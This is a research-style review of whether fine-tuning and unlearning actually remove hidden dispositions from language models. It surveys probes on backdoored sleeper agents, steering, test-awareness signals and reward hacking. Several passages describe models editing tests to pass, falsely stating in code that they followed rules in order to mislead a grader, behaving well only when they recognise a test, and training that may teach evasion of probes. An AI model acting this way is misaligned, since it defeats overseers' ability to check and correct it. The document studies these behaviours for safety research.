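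The likely reason, Anthropic found, is that the difference between prompts that trigger the backdoor and prompts that don't was the largest source of variation among coding questions somewhat before the middle of the network. Many directions will pick up part of a difference that large. Anthropic cautions that inserting the backdoor may have made this difference unusually visible, and that a model that became deceptive naturally might not show anything similar.

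The post also describes the probed models as sleeper agents whose backdoors still work. It compares prompts with and without the trigger, and models with and without a backdoor, but not the same model before and after safety training. The results therefore show that an active disposition can be easy to detect with probes, but leave open whether any trace would be detectable after training had suppressed it.

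A small experiment with Llama-3-8B-Instruct did include a correction. Each prompt began with a made-up description of the user, including gender, education, employment and age, and then asked for an explanation of some topic. The researcher trained the model on 100,000 examples to use the word "surprise" or a variant in its explanation only if the description met a combination of conditions. A second round of training, on ordinary explanations alone, removed the behavior almost completely. At each stage, the researcher used linear probes to predict whether the conditions held, where guessing would be right half the time.

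| Stage | Probe accuracy at the best layer |
|---|---|
| Before any of this training | 74% |
| After learning the habit | 100% |
| After the correction | about 90% |
| After a much longer correction | about 85% |

The probe already reached 74% accuracy on the untouched model because that model represents features such as gender, which correlate with the conditions. Above that baseline, the correction left about 60% of the accuracy gained from learning the habit, and the longer correction left about 40%. The probe can't have learned the whole rule from its 1,000 training examples alone, or it would have scored higher on the untouched model. Something the model learned with the habit therefore remained after the correction removed the behavior.

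The researcher still considered the experiment weak, because nobody can say what 90% accuracy corresponds to. The corrected model might compute the whole rule unreliably, or it might compute a few of the conditions well and never combine them. A better baseline would be a model that never learned the habit but had the same second round of training. Invented properties, such as random ID numbers, would also work better than gender or age, which models represent anyway.

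### Detecting a backdoor and switching it off

If the direction that detects a backdoor also controlled it, subtracting that direction from the hidden states should switch the backdoor off. Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried this in *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026) on 16 backdoored models with up to 8 billion parameters. They were worried about "abliterated" models, open models whose refusal direction someone has removed so that they agree to almost anything. More than 9,000 models on the sharing site Hugging Face have the word in their names. Individuals uploaded most of them, and any of these people could have added a backdoor while removing the refusal direction.

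The researchers built their direction from the six questions in Anthropic's post. Pushing the hidden states along this direction worked no better than pushing them in random directions, and no single push switched off the backdoor across a family of models without breaking the models. A direction built from the trigger did better, but someone who downloads a suspicious model doesn't know the trigger. The steering was the attempted correction here, and the researchers compared the same model with and without it.

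Ghosh's truth probes tracked a persona's answers but did not explain them, and something similar may have happened here. Suppose the trigger adds 1 to one number in the hidden state and 3 to another, and the backdoor depends only on the second. A probe on the first number detects every trigger, but subtracting what it reads leaves the backdoor working because the second number is unchanged. Subtracting the direction built from the trigger, (1, 3), removes both changes and turns the backdoor off.

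However, the two results come from different models. Anthropic measured its high AUROCs on its own sleeper agents, while the steering failed on smaller ones built by others. The gap between detection and control would be firmly established only if the same direction detected the backdoor and failed to control it in one model. Harabor and colleagues also warn that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the damage that steering does to a model's written answers, so steering that appears to remove a backdoor may also have damaged other behavior.

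Successfully steering a model along a direction doesn't show what that direction represents. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single steering vector that makes a language model do four different tasks when applied at four different strengths. Hewitt also found pairs of vectors that each steer the model toward one task but, when added together, steer it toward an unrelated third. Hewitt searched for these vectors deliberately, so ordinary probe directions may not behave this way, but the results show that a direction's effect at one strength is poor evidence of its meaning at another.

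Another approach is to look for the trigger. Qin, Hua and colleagues assumed that an investigator knows which bad action to fear but not what triggers it. They searched for steering vectors that produce the action on prompts without the trigger. They then interpreted these vectors by comparing them with the features of a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks hidden states into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. If a vector resembles a feature for the year 2028, for example, the year is probably the trigger. The method recovered the triggers of toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

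*Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, a 2026 benchmark that includes a backdoor designed to evade detection, reports similar results. Some techniques could flag a model as poisoned, but none reliably revealed the backdoor. If researchers often can't find a trigger they know is there, their failure to find one in a corrected model is weak evidence that the correction worked.

### What fine-tuning adds and what it reuses

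When the earlier version of a model is available, researchers can compare the two versions to see what changed, which they call model diffing. Anthropic likens this to the tools programmers use to review the lines an update changed without rereading the rest of the code. *Watch the Weights (2025)* subtracts the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's and takes the main directions of the difference, which tend to match the newly acquired behaviors. The method doesn't need the fine-tuning data.

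Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that fine-tuning on a narrow topic biases a model's hidden states strongly enough for simple tools to reveal the topic. This supports Anthropic's worry about its own sleeper agents, because researchers usually plant a disposition by narrow fine-tuning, which probably makes it easier to find than one that developed through long and varied training.

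It also complicates tests of corrections, because many corrections are themselves narrow fine-tuning. If developers train a model on a few thousand polite replies to provocations, the difference between the original and corrected models may well point to provocation and insults. That would reveal the subject of the correction, but not whether the old inclination is still there.

Shone and Dunlap, whose work on unlearned models suggested that most methods hide knowledge, also compared fine-tuned models with their base versions neuron by neuron. They studied three kinds of planted behavior: backdoors, emergent misalignment, and traits acquired through subliminal learning. In emergent misalignment, training on one narrow kind of bad behavior, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly in general. In subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from text that another model wrote,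 even though the text has no apparent connection to the trait. They found the neurons behind the trained behavior and used them to build auditing methods that discover such behavior from the weights.

Shone and Dunlap conclude that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons already acquired in pretraining. If so, the neurons a backdoor relies on did much the same job before anyone inserted it, and they will probably keep doing it after someone removes it. Finding them in a corrected model is therefore not evidence of the disposition, because the base model has them too. The evidence would have to be in what activates them and how strongly. Shone and Dunlap compared the base model with the fine-tuned model, which shows how a disposition forms but not what is left after further training removes it.

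Such retraining works quickly on emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang and colleagues at OpenAI used a sparse autoencoder to find features that control the effect, including one for a "toxic persona". They also found that training on a few hundred harmless examples was enough to make a misaligned model behave well again. They compared the model's replies before and after this correction.

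The speed suggests that the retraining made a persona less active without removing it. But the persona feature is probably just as present in an ordinary chat model, which was trained on plenty of fiction with villains, so it would not be surprising if the feature survived. A relearning test on insecure code, with the ordinary chat model as the reference, would be more informative.

### Representations of being tested in released models

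Companies have begun to look for hidden dispositions in the models they release. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains why Anthropic's interpretability team has moved toward this work. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Auditors depend more on a model's hidden states when it writes down less of its reasoning.

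*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a tool that Anthropic used before releasing Claude Opus 4.6. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) has two parts, both of which start as copies of the model being studied. The verbalizer turns a hidden state h into a short text, and the reconstructor turns the text back into a hidden state ĥ. Training minimizes the average of ‖h − ĥ‖², so the text has to contain as much information about h as possible. The trained NLAs recovered 60% to 80% of the variance.

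The generative probes used on unlearned models learn from correct answers, but an NLA learns without being given correct descriptions of hidden states, so auditors don't have to guess in advance which disposition to look for. The drawback is that an NLA's descriptions often contain false details. For example, an NLA may describe a text as naming a particular king when the text is only about the dynasty. The researchers found that broad themes were more reliable than specifics, and that claims were more often true when they recurred over several neighboring tokens.

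In one of their cases, early versions of Opus 4.6 had an unintended disposition to sometimes answer English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. In five such conversations, the NLA's descriptions mentioned the eventual language long before the model used it and almost never mentioned other languages. In one conversation, the descriptions mentioned Russian before the user had mentioned vodka, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed the drink to champagne. The researchers suspected faulty training data and found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language.

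The diagnosis is convincing, but the evidence comes from the faulty versions of the model. After a repair, the model might no longer represent users as secretly Russian, or it might still do so but answer in English anyway. Running the same NLA on the repaired model would show which is true.

Another hidden representation, of whether the model is being tested, matters more for corrections. Suppose safety training teaches a model to behave well only when a situation looks like a test. The unwanted disposition would then survive and could be triggered in any other situation, but behavioral evaluations that look like tests would miss it.

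To measure whether Opus 4.6 represented a situation as a test, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues picked 50 random tokens from each of its responses and had a grader check the NLA's descriptions of them for signs that it did. They counted a response as aware if at least one of the 50 descriptions showed such signs. More than 5% of responses counted as aware on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, the model never mentioned a test in its output.

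The rule flagged only 2 of 50 real coding sessions, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. False alarms must therefore be much rarer than 1% per description, a rate at which the rule would wrongly count 39% of all responses. With just 50 sessions, though, the true rate for ordinary use could be as high as about 14%, so evaluations with rates slightly above 5% may not differ from ordinary use. The measure can also miss awareness. On a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, the NLA detected less awareness than the model openly expressed.

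Two experiments support the measure. On eleven evaluations, rewriting the prompts to be more realistic lowered measured awareness or left it the same, although several of the differences were within noise. The researchers also built a steering vector from the difference between a prompt containing a statement that the model was being tested and a matched prompt without it. Adding this vector raised measured awareness on all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting the vector lowered measured awareness.

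Auditors can use the same vector to test a disposition directly, by suppressing the model's representation of being tested and checking whether the good behavior survives. The Opus 4.6 auditors ran this test on nine alignment evaluations. On six, measured awareness of being tested was already close to zero, so there was little to suppress and the steered behavior provides little evidence about hidden dispositions. On the other three, awareness fell steadily as the steering grew stronger.

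*Neurons for Desperation* relays an Anthropic researcher's account of an experiment on Claude. When the team switched off neurons that respond to apparent tests, the model did more bad things. The report is secondhand and gives no rates, and the experiment compared one model with and without the intervention, not before and after a correction. The result fits the idea that recognizing a test had been suppressing a disposition to misbehave. But the neurons may also help the model notice when a situation is odd. Many safety tests contain something suspicious, and a model that no longer notices it might become careless for that reason alone. Switching off the same number of random neurons would control for general damage. Checking whether the model also became worse at refusing plainly harmful requests in everyday conversations would help to separate the two explanations.

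### An audit with a known answer

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested their tool on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a planted motive. Its training data included documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 biases of the reward models that developers use to score a model's replies. According to the study, these biases include giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate and lower scores to advice to see a doctor. Further training taught Haiku to act on 47 of the biases and to conceal that it was doing so. To succeed, an auditor had to trace the model's odd habits to what it had learned about reward models.

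The auditor was another AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, given different sets of tools. With the NLA, it could find the motive without seeing any training data, which the researchers had not reliably done with earlier tools. A sparse autoencoder revealed individual habits, such as the chocolate, but not the idea that connected them. An NLA trained on a layer just before the middle of the network produced terms about reward models. When the NLA was trained on a layer two-thirds of the way up, its output included specific biases but never the reason for them, so an auditor who tried only that layer would have missed the motive.

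Nobody had tried to remove the motive, so this was a search for a concealed but fully active disposition. The NLA's verbalizer started as a copy of the audited model, so its own weights contained the invented study. Its answers about Oxford may have come partly from those weights rather than from the hidden state it was given. This hardly matters for an auditor, since the knowledge is in the model either way. It would matter for a corrected model, where the question is whether the old motive still appears in the hidden states while the model works. Starting the verbalizer from a model that never saw the Oxford documents would rule out its own weights as the source.

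### Signals that accompany cheating

Released models also reward hack, meaning they get a high score without doing the task as intended, for instance by editing the tests that a program is supposed to pass. *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, reports that three of the most capable open models, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max, did this in 50% to 96% of their runs on three common benchmarks. To find a direction that accompanies cheating, Goodfire subtracted the average hidden states of one group of simple made-up code examples from those of another. Probes for this direction caught cases that another language model had missed when it read the written reasoning.

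To find out what the direction represents, Goodfire looked for ordinary internet text that activates it strongly. One passage describes manufacturers whose computers are fast only during speed tests. Another describes a program that was supposed to turn aerial photographs into street maps and back, and cheated by hiding information in the image. These examples make it plausible that the direction represents cheating. They also show that it responds when the model merely reads about somebody else's cheating.

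Goodfire had not corrected the models, but this finding suggests that a model trained to stop cheating would still activate the direction when it reads about rigged speed tests, and perhaps also when it notices a chance to cheat and doesn't take it. A surviving signal would therefore not be evidence that the correction failed. Researchers would need to measure the signal when the corrected model has a chance to cheat, and compare it with the signal in a model that never learned to cheat.

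Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a related representation in Claude Mythos Preview. In one training run, the model used a macro despite instructions forbidding them and added a line to its code stating that it had used none. The NLA described that line as a way to mislead the grader, although the model's output contained no such reasoning.

They tested whether such representations affect behavior in a simpler setting with Opus 4.6. A user asked for a random odd number, but the system prompt included the information that even numbers would earn a reward, and the model almost always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. The researchers edited the NLA's description so that even numbers earned a penalty, converted the original and edited texts back into hidden states, and added the difference at a single token. This made odd answers more common than adding a random vector did.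 The result shows that the model's answer depended on the represented reward, though only for one artificial prompt on which its behavior was brittle.

Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad*, looked for an internal signal that precedes cheating. They had three open models write 1,774 stories about everyday tasks that were going well or badly, none of which involved cheating, and took the difference between the average hidden states for the two kinds of story. To check the resulting direction, they told the models that their repair had failed the tests for the Nth time and that the test run had taken M seconds. The signal increased with N, leveling off at about ten failures, but did not increase with M.

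They then gave Qwen3.6-27B programming tasks with contradictory tests, so that the model could pass only by cheating. Over the ten turns before the model first edited a test file, the signal rose from about 3.8% to 6.1% of the hidden state's length. In runs without cheating, it rose by only 0.2 percentage points. After the model cheated, the signal dropped to 0.8%, near its level on solvable tasks. No particular level predicted cheating, since in 73% of the honest runs the signal at some point reached the level at which other runs cheated. The rise within a run was a better predictor, with an AUROC of 0.77.

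Subtracting the direction reduced the cheating. The table shows results for one task on which Qwen normally cheats in 97% of runs. The strength is a fraction of the hidden state's length. The last column covers runs without cheating and shows how often the model pointed out, after a rejection, that the tests contradict each other.

| Strength of the subtraction | Runs with cheating | Replies that point out the contradiction |
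|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97% | not given |
| 0.125 | 83% | not given |
| 0.25 | 39% | 99% |
| 0.375 | 10% | 54% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 10% |

At a strength of 0.25, the model still recognized that the tests were impossible but kept submitting honest repairs for longer. At 0.5 it never cheated, but in 13 of 20 runs it repeatedly reported that the tests had passed, even right after a message saying they had failed. The model had largely stopped registering failure, so it had little reason to cheat, which makes 0.5 look like the best correction in the table if judged by cheating rate alone.

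None of this changed Qwen's weights, so the disposition was certainly still there, and the 97% rate would return as soon as the researchers stopped steering. Fine-tuning could lower the rate by either route, or by weakening the tendency to cheat after repeated failures. These three outcomes might be hard to tell apart from behavior alone, but the internal signal could help. If the signal still rises with every failure in the corrected model, but the model reports the contradiction and stops, then it has not merely stopped registering failures.

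In the steering experiment, the push at a strength of 0.25 was about ten times as large as the natural rise before cheating, so it may have worked partly through effects that never occur in a normal run. The signal also varies between models. In Gemma-4-31B, it rose before cheating on the impossible programming tasks but not on a set of business assignments, where most cheating runs opened a competitor's file after at most one rejection. In GPT-OSS-20B, on problems that had honest solutions, it was high throughout the runs that cheated and just as high in runs that failed honestly. An auditor who relied on Qwen's pattern to check a corrected GPT-OSS could not tell whether the model had stopped cheating or was about to cheat.

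## Corrections trained against the probe itself

When a probe can still decode a fact after a correction, developers can keep training the model until the probe fails. The probe may fail because the fact is gone, or because the fact survives in a form that this probe can't decode.

### A probe inside the training loop

Reisizadeh and colleagues, whose generative probes recovered supposedly forgotten answers from corrected models, propose a method called PARS (Probe-Adversarial Representation Suppression). It nests one training problem inside another. The inner step fits a generative probe at each of several layers to predict the forget-set text as well as possible. The outer step changes the model so that even these best probes do badly:

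min over θ of [ L_f(θ) + α L_r(θ) − (β/m) L_p(θ, φ*(θ)) ]

θ is the model's weights, L_f is the NPO loss on the forget set, and L_r is the ordinary training loss on the retain set. L_p is the sum of the probes' losses at m layers, and φ*(θ) is the set of probe weights that minimizes this sum for the current model. α and β set the balance between the terms. Because of the minus sign, minimizing the whole expression raises the best probes' loss. A probe's loss is 0.69 if it gives each correct token a probability of 50%, and 3.0 if it gives each one 5%.

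PARS avoids the unlimited loss that ruins models under gradient ascent, as long as the inner step keeps the probe well fitted to the model as it changes. A probe with all its weights at zero gives every token the same probability, so the best probe's loss at one layer can't exceed the logarithm of the vocabulary size, about 11.8 for the small Llama model used on TOFU. A poorly fitted probe can have a much higher loss, which the outer step could then keep raising.

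The researchers used four layers on each benchmark, which added about two hours of training. Lower scores in the table mean less leakage. The relearning tests again use 75 steps of fine-tuning, and SAM is the version of NPO designed to resist relearning.

| Test | NPO | SAM | PARS |
|---|---|---|---|
| MUSE articles | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.9 |
| MUSE articles after relearning | 41.5 | 41.3 | 26.8 |
| MUSE questions | 41.3 | 42.3 | 40.1 |
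| MUSE questions after relearning | 50.1 | 50.1 | 45.3 |
| TOFU, one reply | 18.6 | not tested | 13.0 |
| TOFU, best of 64 replies | 75.9 | not tested | 73.7 |
| TOFU after relearning | 20.4 | not tested | 20.4 |

The paper's text overstates these results. After relearning, PARS's score on the MUSE articles is 35% lower than SAM's, not 61% as the text reports, and its score on the questions is about 10% lower, not 19%. On TOFU, the model still scores 13.0 with a single reply, though the text reports perfect forgetting. Its best-of-64 score is 73.7, which is 13% lower than the original model's 84.3, not 82.7% lower as reported.

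On TOFU, training against the probes gave PARS no lasting advantage over NPO. With relearning, PARS rose from 13.0 to 20.4 and NPO from 18.6 to 20.4. The gain on the MUSE articles lasted, but how close it comes to erasure is unknown because the researchers did not run the same 75 steps on a model that had never seen the articles.

### Overshooting the reference model

PARS scored far lower than other correction methods on Min-K%++, a test of how strongly a model's output suggests that it was trained on the forget set. For each token of a text, the test takes the log-probability the model gives it, subtracts the average log-probability under the model's own predictions at that point, and divides by the standard deviation. The score is the average of the lowest 40% of these values. On TOFU, PARS scored −104.6, compared with −1.8 for the original model and between −3.1 and −6.3 for the models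 corrected by other methods.

The researchers count lower scores as better, but it's hard to see how a model that had merely never read about the authors could score −104.6. If a model gives one wrong token a probability of 99.99% and the correct token the remaining 0.01%, the correct token's score is −100. A model without any information about Carmen Montenegro should be unsure of her genre, whereas −104.6 suggests near-certainty that the true answer is wrong. The paper doesn't give a score for TOFU's reference model, which would show how abnormal this is.

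Gao and colleagues ran into a similar problem with image classifiers, and they did train reference models. To keep a network from forgetting a class just by turning that class's row of the output matrix away, they set each row equal to its class's average hidden state and recomputed it as training went on. The output can then change only if the hidden states change. They added this constraint to five existing unlearning methods. These are the results for one forgotten CIFAR-10 class, in percent:

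| Method with tied rows | Model's own accuracy on the class | Probe accuracy | Difference from the reference (77.35) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random-label | 80.70 | 85.71 | +8.36 |
| SalUn | 78.07 | 84.68 | +7.33 |
| NegGrad+ | 54.50 | 68.02 | −9.33 |
| SCRUB | 33.78 | 60.68 | −16.67 |
| UNSIR | 12.91 | 31.16 | −46.19 |

With the rows tied, most of the methods no longer forget. The random-label network still recognizes four fifths of the class it was supposed to forget, so its high probe score isn't evidence of hidden knowledge. Without the constraint, NegGrad+ had a probe score of 67.09 and the network's own accuracy on the class was zero, so tying the rows made forgetting worse in the output without improving it in the hidden states. Gao and colleagues' method scores below the reference model in only 19 of 30 combinations across all their datasets, although they write that it does so consistently.

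UNSIR is the exception. It trains the network on noise designed to raise the error on the forgotten class, then repairs the damage using the retained classes. With tied rows, it lowered the probe's score to 31.16%, 46 points below the reference, while the network still classified 91.79% of the other images correctly, two points less than the original. UNSIR therefore removed or scrambled more than the training on that class had added. That is too much if the aim is only to undo that training.

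Going too far has a drawback even when the model remains useful, because an observer can detect it. Chen, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, found that a simple classifier can tell from a language model's logits, or even just its written answers, whether the model has undergone unlearning. The classifier was right more than 90% of the time on prompts unrelated to the forgotten material. Unlearning also leaves traces in the intermediate hidden states, and it was easier to detect in larger models. Deepak, Mou and colleagues, in *Identifying Unlearned Data in LLMs via Membership Inference Attacks*, warn that an attacker may be able to infer which items a developer removed, even without retrieving any of their content. That could itself violate the privacy of someone who asked a company to delete their data.

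It may be hard to remove enough without removing too much. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* reports that it is "exceptionally challenging" to make a model forget something irreversibly while leaving the rest of the model intact, and identifies one case that seems to achieve this.

### A probe that gets every answer wrong

Rupa and Andy (2026), in *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, trained against a probe for memorization in general. Pythia-70M, a small open model, recites several standard texts almost word for word, including the opening of the MIT software license. For each text, they wrote a paraphrase in the same style, which the model had not memorized. They then trained a linear probe to separate originals from paraphrases on all the texts but one, and tested it on the one left out, so that it couldn't pass by recognizing particular sentences.

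Any two versions of a text differ somewhat, so the researchers subtracted the same procedure's accuracy at separating two unmemorized paraphrases. Averaged over layers, the remaining gap was 0.35 for Pythia-70M, 0.19 for GPT-2 Medium and 0.30 for Mistral-7B. The texts therefore seem to share a signature, though not all of it comes from memorization. On one set of seven texts, an untrained copy of Pythia-70M had a gap of 0.19, compared with 0.32 for the trained model. The two differ most in the later layers, where the untrained model's gap disappears.

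The model seems able to recite memorized texts without the signature that the probe detects. When Rupa and Andy deleted the probe's direction at one layer, the gap there fell from 0.64 to 0.16, but the memorized texts lost at most 0.116 in log-probability per token, so a typical token kept at least about 89% of its probability. A correction could therefore remove the signature and leave the text recoverable.

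The opposite failure is also possible. The researchers trained a tiny network that had memorized nine strings to stop reciting them by having it imitate a network that had never memorized them. The retrained network's probability of completing the strings fell below one in ten thousand, but the probe still scored 0.92 on it, compared with at most 0.66 on the network it imitated.

Their own method, PGA, adds a penalty at each chosen layer:

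(w · (h_memorized − h_paraphrase))²

The vector w is the probe's direction, scaled to length one. On Pythia-70M, it was refitted every 25 steps. A second term preserves the model's predictions on other text. After training, the average token of a memorized text was about 26 times less likely. Perplexity, which measures how badly the model predicts, rose by 13% on other text. A fresh probe on the last layer then scored 0.000 on the held-out texts.

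In May 2026, the paper's title described the method as erasing the signature "below chance", but Rupa and Andy warn against that reading in the revised version. A probe with no information is right about half the time, but reversing the answers of a probe that is always wrong makes it always right. They therefore now report the larger of the accuracy and one minus the accuracy, which turns 0.000 into 1.000. They conclude that the training reversed the signature and left the classes fully separable.

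The leave-one-out design probably explains the zero. A simple reversal can't, because they fitted the probe after the correction, so it would have learned the reversed direction and classified the left-out texts correctly. Suppose there are three texts, and along some direction the memorized version lies above its paraphrase by 2, −1 and −1. The average is zero, so the texts share no signature. If the text with +2 is left out, the probe learns from the other two that memorized versions lie lower, which is wrong for the left-out text. If a text with −1 is left out, the remaining two average +0.5, so the probe learns that memorized versions lie higher and is wrong again, which means it misclassifies all three texts.

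PGA creates this situation by pushing the average difference toward zero. On this account, a score of zero shows that each memorized text still differs from its paraphrase, since the probe would score at chance if there were no difference. It doesn't show that an attacker could reverse the probe and use it on texts outside the experiment. Testing memorized texts left out of the PGA training would show whether a common signature remains.

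Using only seven texts adds to the uncertainty. With so few, taking the larger of the two accuracies gives an uninformative probe an average score of 0.66. Over four further training runs, the corrected score on the last layer averaged 0.893. With shuffled labels, the best of five layers reaches 0.929 about one time in twenty.

### Training against probes for harmful and dishonest replies

The same idea can target dispositions. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) starts with two models that comply with harmful requests, one of which is Llama 3 8B Instruct with its refusal direction removed. The researchers trained probes to separate harmful replies from harmless ones, then fine-tuned the models so that the probes would classify their replies as harmless. A second loss term kept the models' answers to ordinary requests close to the originals. The researchers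 kept updating the probes during fine-tuning.

On a scale from 0 (harmless) to 1, the Llama model's replies to 40 harmful requests scored 0.76 before the correction, 0.22 after training against a single linear probe, and 0.05 after training against a set of 16 nonlinear probes. Llama 3 8B Instruct with its refusals intact scored 0.09. The corrected models hardly ever refused outright. Asked how to make a bomb, one said that a "bomb" is an exceptionally tasty dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. Many other replies, especially from the second model, Mistral 7B, were broken text, which also counts as harmless.

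The researchers then fitted new linear probes. These detected harmful text with an AUROC of 0.90 and 0.87 in the two corrected Llama models, compared with 0.89 before correction. In a parallel experiment on honesty, Qwen3-14B's share of honest answers under pressure rose from 47% to between 63% and 75%, and new probes for dishonesty still scored 0.98 or 0.99.

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* presents this as evidence against a warning from the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who in 2025 called training on interpretability signals "the most forbidden technique" because it may teach models to evade the tools. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, argued in 2026 that the approach deserves research. The result does show that later monitors can still work after this training. But the new probes only detect harmful text, which a model has to recognize to avoid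 writing it. Models can also keep a behavior while a given probe fails to detect it. In the runs where harmful compliance persisted, new probes again scored 0.90 and 0.87, so their score can't show whether a correction worked.

Fine-tuning was more revealing. The researchers trained the corrected Llama models for 75 steps on 400 ordinary conversations with no harmful content. The harmfulness of the best corrected model rose from 0.09 to 0.83, above the 0.76 it had before the correction. The same training moved Llama 3 8B Instruct only from 0.11 to 0.12. That model is a good control because the researchers had made the harmful version from it by removing its refusals. The ordinary conversations can't have taught the corrected model to help with harmful requests, or they would have taught Llama 3 8B Instruct too. The corrected model still had the tendency to comply, and a small amount of training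 brought it back.

The researchers suggest, but did not test, that further training overrode the small set of weights in which they had stored the correction. Another attack did not reveal this weakness. When they again tried to remove the refusal direction, the scores of the models trained against updated probes changed by at most 0.07, while that of Llama 3 8B Instruct rose from 0.09 to 0.76. However, removing this direction would have little effect on a model that already rarely refuses.

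### What a failed probe is worth afterwards

Suppose a probe fails on 90% of the models that have lost a fact and on 30% of the models that still hold it. A failure then triples the odds that the fact is gone. If developers train every model to make this probe fail, it will fail on nearly all of them, whether or not they have lost the fact, so a failure no longer changes the odds. A success is still evidence that the model holds the fact, since it happened despite the training.

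The most common reply is to fit a fresh probe after training, as Reisizadeh and colleagues did for PARS. On the question about Elton John's stag party, probes on three other corrected models had output 2005, while the new probe at layer 28 output "2 Silicon Valley techies". But layer 28 is one of the four layers PARS trained against, and the inner step of PARS fits this same kind of probe, so the new probe mostly measures whether the training met its objective. It would detect a correction that only worked against one outdated set of probe weights, which is worth ruling out, but it can't detect information stored in some other form.

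Probes of a different type are better evidence. PGA constrains only the last token's hidden state, so Rupa and Andy tried probes on the average hidden state over all tokens. These still separated memorized texts from paraphrases with 0.91 to 0.96 accuracy in the middle layers. They then extended the training to the averages, and the accuracy of a fresh linear probe dropped to 0.55 at one of those layers. The best of several nonlinear probes still reached 0.79 there, and accuracy returned to 0.93 at the last layer. Linear probes on the averages were an independent test only until the training targeted the averages. After that, only the nonlinear probes could add new evidence.

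Causal tests measure something different from probes, and none of these corrections was trained against one. If patching hidden states from a PARS model into the original model restored the forgotten answers, that would be strong evidence of retention. If it didn't, that would be weaker evidence of removal than it seems. PARS makes its hidden states unreadable to probes that start as copies of the model's output matrix, and the original model's last layers feed into a very similar matrix, so the same change could defeat both the probes and the patching test without removing the fact.

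Relearning tests don't depend on any decoder, and they revealed the most in these cases. They erased PARS's advantage on TOFU and restored the Llama models' compliance. Developers can optimize for relearning tests too, as SAM does. Choosing among finished models has a similar but milder effect. The NPO model that Lee and colleagues chose partly by their patching score did better on that score, but some of the improvement may come from the selection itself. Testing the chosen model on facts that weren't used in the selection would show how much.
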